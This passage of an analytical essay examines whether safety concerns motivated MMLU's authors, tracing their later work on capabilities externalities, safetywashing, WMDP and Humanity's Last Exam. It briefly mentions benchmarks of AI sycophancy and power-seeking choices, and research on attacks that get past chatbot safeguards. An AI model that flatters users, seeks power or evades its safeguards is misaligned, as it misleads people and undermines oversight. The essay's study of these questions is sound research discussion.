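The gap is short enough that the intention to use the test for forecasting may have come earlier, and some of the background supports this. Steinhardt had spent a year at Open Philanthropy and OpenAI before he became a professor, and Imbue's notes on the interview mention that he learned about scaling there. He would have met people who took AI forecasts seriously. The idea of forecasting AI progress was also circulating by the end of 2020, when Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020) invited the public to compete for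 prizes by predicting advances in AI, including some more than two years away.

MMLU's suitability for forecasting is very weak evidence of why it was built, because almost any hard benchmark with a public record of scores can serve as a forecasting question. MMLU had a fixed scoring rule, an estimate of expert performance to aim for and, in 2020, plenty of room for improvement, all of which a forecaster would want. But the contest worked just as well with CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2, which other researchers had built to train and test vision systems.

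Three of the test's seven authors later used it for forecasting, which was most likely not part of their original plan. Steinhardt had a safety reason for forecasting, and he, Burns and Hendrycks acted on it within a year of the test's release. This makes it more plausible that they already cared about the pace of AI progress in 2020, but it doesn't show that they built the test to track it. The correspondence behind the March 2021 contract could show whether they did. If Steinhardt was discussing MMLU with Hypermind or Open Philanthropy before 7 September 2020, then he had planned the test and the forecasts together. A private prediction from that summer of when models would reach expert level would be nearly as strong evidence, especially if one of the authors had proposed checking it every year.

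## What the authors built afterwards

For a year after MMLU's release, its authors kept building tests of general ability. Five of the seven worked on the MATH dataset, released in March 2021, and six co-wrote APPS, a programming test from the same year. In September 2021, a month after the forecasting contest opened, Hendrycks and Steinhardt published an agenda for safety research.

Hendrycks later ran a safety organization, but this is only weak evidence that safety was a major reason for building MMLU. He already held a fellowship for students interested in AI's long-term effects, so he was likely to end up in safety whatever he wanted from the test. Suppose a reader starts with a 30% chance that safety was a major reason, and thinks Hendrycks had a 95% chance of later running a safety organization if it was and an 85% chance if it wasn't. Learning that he does run one should raise the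 30% to 0.285 / (0.285 + 0.595), or about 32%. His later work on tests like MMLU is more informative, because he and his colleagues had to explain what such tests are for.

### Measurement as a safety problem

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research agenda with four parts: robustness (withstanding attacks and rare, extreme events), monitoring (spotting hazards), alignment, and systemic safety (using machine learning to protect the setting in which AI operates, for example against cyberattacks).

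Hendrycks and his co-authors treated measurement as part of monitoring. They argued that developers can make a model safer if they know what it can do, but that developers often don't know. Larger versions of GPT-3 could do arithmetic that nobody had explicitly trained them to do. After an image generator was released, its users discovered that they got better pictures by adding "generated by Unreal Engine", the name of a video-game engine, to their requests. Hendrycks and his co-authors worried that people might one day discover in the same way that a model gives good instructions for building bombs. They recommended that large research groups scan models for many possible capabilities, and that researchers work on measuring and extrapolating capabilities.

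The MMLU paper doesn't make this argument, but two of its authors made it a year later. MMLU partly fits the agenda, since a 57-subject exam is one way to find out what a model can do. But Hendrycks and colleagues wanted testing to concentrate on capabilities that could cause harm or directly reduce it, such as running malicious code or writing convincing falsehoods. They also wanted a set of tests that keeps changing. MMLU is fixed, and most of its subjects have little to do with any hazard.

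Calibration fits better. The MMLU paper had warned against trusting a model whose confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy. The 2021 agenda has a section on the problem and explains that it matters for safety because people who supervise an AI system have to decide when to trust it and when to overrule it, and if they can't tell, they may hand over too much control. Hendrycks had worked on a closely related problem, detecting unfamiliar inputs, since 2016, so he quite likely already saw calibration as a safety issue when he and his co-authors measured GPT-3's. That would explain why they measured calibration, but not why they built a test covering 57 subjects.

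The agenda also recommends teaching models the law, because a model that works in legal settings has to understand justice. It states the limits of moral knowledge more bluntly than the MMLU paper does, giving the example of sociopaths, who can know what is right without being inclined to do it.

### Capabilities externalities

In June 2022, Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika, another of the seven, proposed a rule for deciding which projects make AI safer in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. They concluded that greater intelligence has a mixed effect on safety, because a smarter model may avoid accidents but may also do more damage if it pursues the wrong goal or if someone uses it maliciously. A researcher who improves a safety score by making the model smarter therefore hasn't clearly made anyone safer. Hendrycks and Mazeika called the gain in general ability a capabilities externality.

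Suppose an image classifier labels 75% of ordinary photographs correctly and detects 70% of the unfamiliar inputs it should flag. Two researchers report the same safety gain, each raising detection to 80%. The first leaves accuracy at 75%, while the second also raises it to 85%. If classifiers with 85% accuracy usually detect about 80% of unfamiliar inputs anyway, the rule favors the first researcher's work, because the field would have reached the second's result without any safety research.

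Under the rule, researchers should measure how much their method advances the safety goal and how much it improves general capabilities, such as accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended improving the balance between the two, and suggested that more cautious researchers try to leave general capabilities unchanged.

Hendrycks and Mazeika answered several objections. Some researchers say they must make models more capable before they can study certain long-term safety problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika replied that there are plenty of other safety problems to study now, and that the rest of the field will supply more capable models anyway. Others say that a group with good intentions should race ahead and build powerful AI first. They replied that nobody can count on keeping a large lead, and that even a group that had one might reduce risk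 more by spending the money on safety research.

The rule is meant for methods that change models, so it is awkward to apply to MMLU, which is a test and changes nothing until somebody reacts to it. The most obvious reaction is to try to raise the score, so the rule should be applied to that work.

- **The safety goal.** The MMLU paper gives one only for law and morality, which make up about 21% of the questions, and arguably for calibration, which isn't part of the score.
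- **The effect on general capabilities.** Hendrycks and Mazeika count accuracy on typical tasks as a general capability. MMLU's score is accuracy on ordinary exam questions, so raising it means raising general capabilities almost by definition.
- **The balance.** If a developer improves a model's accuracy in law and morality by 20 points and changes nothing else, the overall score rises by 0.214 × 20, or 4.3 points. Another developer can get the same 4.3 points from chemistry and history. The score doesn't distinguish between them.

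MMLU therefore fails the rule as a target for developers. It might still pass as a warning, if the people it alerted did more to reduce risk than the developers who chased the score did to increase it. Hendrycks and Mazeika argued for safety benchmarks by saying that good benchmarks make research goals concrete and attract large efforts from the research community. This presumably holds for benchmarks of general ability too. But they also pointed out that research on general capabilities is far from neglected, so one more target probably makes less difference there.

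Developers can also train models on a benchmark's questions. MMLU offered little training material, but MATH offered much more. Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution that he thought developers were training on MATH's 7,500 training problems, since making a similar collection would cost them several million dollars. He considered this legitimate, and it is, but it is also a clear case of a capabilities externality.

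In the body of their paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrated the rule with anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual inputs or behavior. They showed that researchers can improve it without making a model much more accurate. They didn't apply the rule to MMLU there, and they cited the ETHICS paper but not MMLU. MMLU, their best-known test, came out in 2020, two years before the rule, and would have struggled to meet it.

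### The Center for AI Safety and the seven careers

By 2023, Hendrycks was running the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). That year it published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. They had spent years building the most capable models, so people with almost any earlier motive could evidently sign it. The statement is good evidence of what Hendrycks believed in 2023, but it does not mention tests.

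The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) adopted the 2022 rule as policy. In an overview of its work, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, the center describes its aim as reducing severe, society-wide risks from AI, and rules out research that makes a model safer only by making it more capable.

The overview also lists papers, some from well before CAIS existed. Fourteen are from before 2022, the oldest from 2016. Three of those, including the ETHICS paper, appeared in the months before MMLU. MMLU, MATH and APPS are not on the list.

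Whoever drew up the list probably didn't consider MMLU safety research. MMLU is the most famous thing CAIS's director, Hendrycks, has made, so it is unlikely to have been left out by accident. CAIS doesn't exclude tests of general ability either, since the list has three later ones under the label "Capability Benchmark." Hendrycks hasn't hidden his connection with MMLU and has discussed it at length in interviews, so it seems less likely that CAIS omitted the test out of embarrassment that AI companies use it in their announcements.

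Two of his co-authors joined him. Mazeika was still at the University of Illinois in 2022, but both he and Steven Basart gave CAIS as their affiliation in 2024. The other four also went on to do research related to safety:

- Andy Zou was the first author of two papers in 2023, one on attacks that get around the safeguards of chatbots, the other on understanding models through their internal representations.
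- Collin Burns worked with Steinhardt on a 2022 paper about discovering what a language model treats as true without relying on human labels.
- Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor, co-wrote the 2021 agenda and continued to work on forecasting, including a 2022 project on using neural networks to predict world events.
- Dawn Song, also a Berkeley professor, was one of 15 authors of a 2024 paper on safeguards that are hard to remove from open-weight models.

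All seven have therefore co-written at least one paper that could plausibly be called safety work. This is not very surprising, since five had already co-written the ETHICS paper and several had worked together on how models fail on unfamiliar inputs, which the 2021 agenda includes under safety. Author lists in machine learning are also long, and a professor may join one because a student is doing the work. Song's place on a list of 15 is very weak evidence of what she wanted from MMLU four years earlier.

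### How three of the authors classified MMLU

In 2024, Basart, Mazeika and Hendrycks helped devise a way to check whether a safety benchmark measures anything other than general ability. They wanted to expose "safetywashing", the practice of passing off improvements in capability as improvements in safety (Ren, Basart and colleagues, *Safetywashing*, 2024). Hendrycks came up with the idea for the paper.

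The method starts with the scores of several dozen models on 12 benchmarks of general ability. The researchers rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, which prevents a benchmark with widely spread scores from dominating. They then use principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, to find the weighted combination of benchmarks along which the models differ most. If z_ij is model i's rescaled score on benchmark j and w_j is the benchmark's weight, the model's capabilities score is

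C_i = Σ w_j z_ij.

Finally, they rank the models by capabilities score and by safety benchmark score, and compare the two rankings with Spearman's correlation. The correlation is 100% if the order is the same and −100% if it is reversed. With five models, swapping the top two gives 1 − (6 × 2) / (5 × 24), or 90%.

MMLU is one of the 12 benchmarks in the capabilities score, along with MATH, HellaSwag, PIQA and LAMBADA, and probably counts for roughly a twelfth of it. Among models fine-tuned for chat or instructions, the average correlation between two of the benchmarks was 67.5%. If every pair had exactly that correlation, all 12 would get the same weight, and the capabilities score would account for (1 + 11 × 0.675) / 12, or 70.2%, of the variation in benchmark scores. Ren and colleagues report 70.8%, so the real weights are unlikely to be far from equal.

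For each safety benchmark, they set the direction of the score so that higher means safer. Some of the results for chat models were:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capabilities score |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Telling users what they want to hear | −66.8% |
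| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lack of knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

ETHICS correlated more strongly with general ability than the 12 capability benchmarks did, on average, with one another. The exact figure is uncertain, because with only 26 models a 95% confidence interval would run from about 63% to 92%, and models from the same developer aren't really independent. But even 63% would be high. A little of the correlation arises because MMLU's Moral Scenarios questions come from ETHICS, but these make up only 6.4% of MMLU, which is just one of the 12 benchmarks.

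This result undercuts the strongest safety passage in the MMLU paper, where the authors asked researchers to make a special effort on law and moral scenarios. Ren and colleagues advised safety researchers not to work on problems that larger models will probably solve anyway, and moral knowledge appears to be one of them. Calibration, which they measured on MMLU questions with the root-mean-square error, had a correlation of only 20.1% with accuracy. By this later standard, calibration, a side measurement in the MMLU paper, was more relevant to safety than the paper's moral questions.

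A test with a high correlation can still be useful. A developer may want to know whether a particular model recognizes cruelty well enough to answer a helpline, even if every larger model would do better. Ren and colleagues were instead asking where safety researchers should put their effort.

They also described "safety by association," the habit of treating a paper as safety research because a safety team or a famous safety researcher produced it. MMLU is an obvious candidate, given what Hendrycks became known for, but he, Basart and Mazeika put it on the capabilities side of the comparison without suggesting that it belonged on the other. This is the closest they have come to applying their own rule to the test. It shows how they classify MMLU as an instrument, but there may still have been a safety motive for building it, since people can measure capabilities because they are worried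 about them.

### Scores that should stay low

In 2024, four of MMLU's authors (Hendrycks, Basart, Zou and Mazeika) helped build WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. WMDP is also a multiple-choice exam, with 4,157 questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security, but its makers wanted models to score poorly on it. They used it to estimate how much hazardous knowledge a model has, and to test unlearning, which means removing that knowledge while leaving the model's general abilities mostly intact.

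MMLU has a Virology section in which a higher score is better. But in 2024 Hendrycks told The Cognitive Revolution about a planned virology test on which he wanted scores to stay low, because a model that did very well might help someone make a biological weapon. The test would show a model a photograph of a virology lab and ask what to do next to reach a given goal. Hendrycks was among the CAIS researchers and others who published a *Virology Capabilities Test* the following April.

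The interviewer had asked Hendrycks what responsibility benchmark makers have for the direction of the field, and gave the example of a benchmark in which AI agents try to make money online. Hendrycks said developers shouldn't try to improve on some tests, such as the virology test. He added that the easiest way for an agent to make a lot of money online might be to scam people. He also said that "we haven't been thinking that much about the ethics of these benchmarks," because chatbots couldn't do much harm. It isn't clear whether he meant his own group or the whole field. If he included himself, the admission is significant, because an author who built MMLU mainly for safety reasons would surely have thought about what the test might encourage.

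In the same conversation, he said that measuring AI could do more than inform people. If the world decided that AI was advancing too fast, it might want to limit the pace. He suggested, for example, that a hundredfold gain in efficiency per year might be too much, while threefold or tenfold might be acceptable. Enforcing such a limit would require a way to measure progress that kept working after AI systems had overtaken people.

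MMLU can't do this, because a model that has answered every sound question correctly can't show further improvement on it. Hendrycks had in mind a test made of computer-generated patterns that come with their simplest solution, even if no person could find it. He didn't explain how to convert a score on these puzzles into a threefold or tenfold gain, and a limit would be hard to enforce without that conversion.

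He sounded much more relaxed about MMLU itself. The best models had scored in the high 80s since GPT-4, and he expected the next generation to reach the 90s. After that, he said, the test would no longer be "a guide for frontier development." He mentioned this as a limitation of an aging test and didn't seem troubled that developers had been using it as a guide until then.

### Humanity's Last Exam

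CAIS returned to general exams in January 2025 with Humanity's Last Exam, which it built with the data company Scale AI. Hendrycks was one of the senior authors, Mazeika was on the organizing team, and Zou and Song are listed as contributors.

Phan, Gatti and colleagues built *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) because the best models were scoring over 90% on MMLU. They collected 2,500 harder questions in more than 100 subjects from nearly 1,000 experts. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The organizers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Writers had to test each question on several leading models and could submit it only if the models failed. They made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions passed this test and went to expert reviewers.

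In the first results, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7%. Its o3-mini scored highest, at 13.4%, but took only the questions without images. These models are now long out of date. Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025.

Phan and colleagues acknowledged that the screening was partly responsible for the low scores. It also complicates their finding that models were badly overconfident, with calibration errors above 70%. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 100 questions with 80% confidence and gets 80 right. If the organizers keep only the 20 it got wrong, it has 80% confidence and 0% accuracy on those, so it looks overconfident even though its confidence matched its accuracy on the full set. This effect applies most directly to the models used for screening, and probably to some extent to others that make similar mistakes. MMLU's authors did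 not screen their questions against models, so their calibration results don't have this problem.

The stated purposes are strikingly different from those of 2020:

| | MMLU paper | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Who should use the results | Researchers | Researchers, policymakers and the public |
| AI risk | Not mentioned by that name | One of the discussions the exam should inform, along with governance |
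| Weapons of mass destruction | Included in Security Studies | Banned from the questions |
| Future scores | No forecast | Over 50% plausible within a year |

Phan and colleagues hoped that a common measure would help scientists and policymakers discuss where AI is heading, what the risks are and what rules might be needed. This hope meets the standard for a safety motive reasonably well, although they state it briefly and name no particular harm. Their reason also resembles the one Hendrycks later gave for MMLU, that he had wanted researchers to take the speed of progress seriously.

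Yet Humanity's Last Exam also gives developers a target. Phan and colleagues advised that future models should become more accurate and use computing power efficiently. They kept some questions private, but only to detect models trained too closely on the public ones.

A few months earlier, Ren and colleagues had described this double role, in which a benchmark sets up a competition among developers and also provides information that can guide policy. The two roles conflict because both depend on the same published score. Keeping the questions secret would stop developers from training on them, but companies would still want the highest score as long as scores were public. Keeping the scores secret too would end the competition, but the public would get no warning. WMDP avoids the conflict because lower scores are better, but this works only for abilities that almost nobody wants a model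 to have, which rules out subjects like law and medicine.

How much this matters depends on how much a benchmark speeds up progress. Hendrycks has argued that computing power and data drive most of it. If he is right, models would have improved at roughly the same pace without MMLU, so it provided a warning while adding little to that pace. But a test can help a company decide which training methods to keep, and a high score can help it attract customers and investors. Hendrycks recalled that some language researchers disliked MMLU when it came out because they thought it would encourage developers to make models memorize the web. They were concerned about the direction of research rather than danger, but they already foresaw that people would aim for the score.

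### Reading the later work back into 2020

Humanity's Last Exam states purposes that were not necessarily behind MMLU. By 2025, governments were debating AI laws, and a paper on testing could mention risk and governance without surprising reviewers. In 2020, mentioning them might have irritated reviewers. The difference between the two papers could therefore reflect changes in what was acceptable to write as well as in what the authors wanted.

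In August 2021, after seeing the forecasts for MATH and MMLU, Steinhardt said he now expected faster progress than before. The safety agenda he co-wrote with Hendrycks appeared the following month. They may already have had its call to measure and extrapolate capabilities in mind when they released MMLU, but it could just as easily have come from a year of watching models improve and commissioning forecasts. The agenda is the earliest of their later works and so the best guide to what they thought in 2020, but it appeared after the events most likely to have changed their views.

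As the founder of a safety organization, Hendrycks also had an incentive to describe MMLU as a warning, and his remarks to the press about being alarmed fit that. In their research papers, though, he and his colleagues used MMLU as a measure of general capability, and CAIS claimed the ETHICS paper but not MMLU. Because these choices go against the incentive, they are stronger evidence than the interviews of how he and his colleagues classify the test.

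The later record is weaker evidence of why the seven authors made MMLU. CAIS now separates safety research from capabilities research more strictly than they did in anything they had published by 2020. Someone could have built MMLU then partly to show how fast AI was advancing, adopted the stricter rule two years later, and concluded that the test didn't count as safety research. But the later record does make it unlikely that they had weighed the danger of giving developers a target and decided that the warning was worth it. Hendrycks and Mazeika discussed that kind of trade-off at length in 2022, when MMLU would have been a natural example, and Hendrycks was asked about it directly in 2024. He didn't mention having faced it with MMLU either time.
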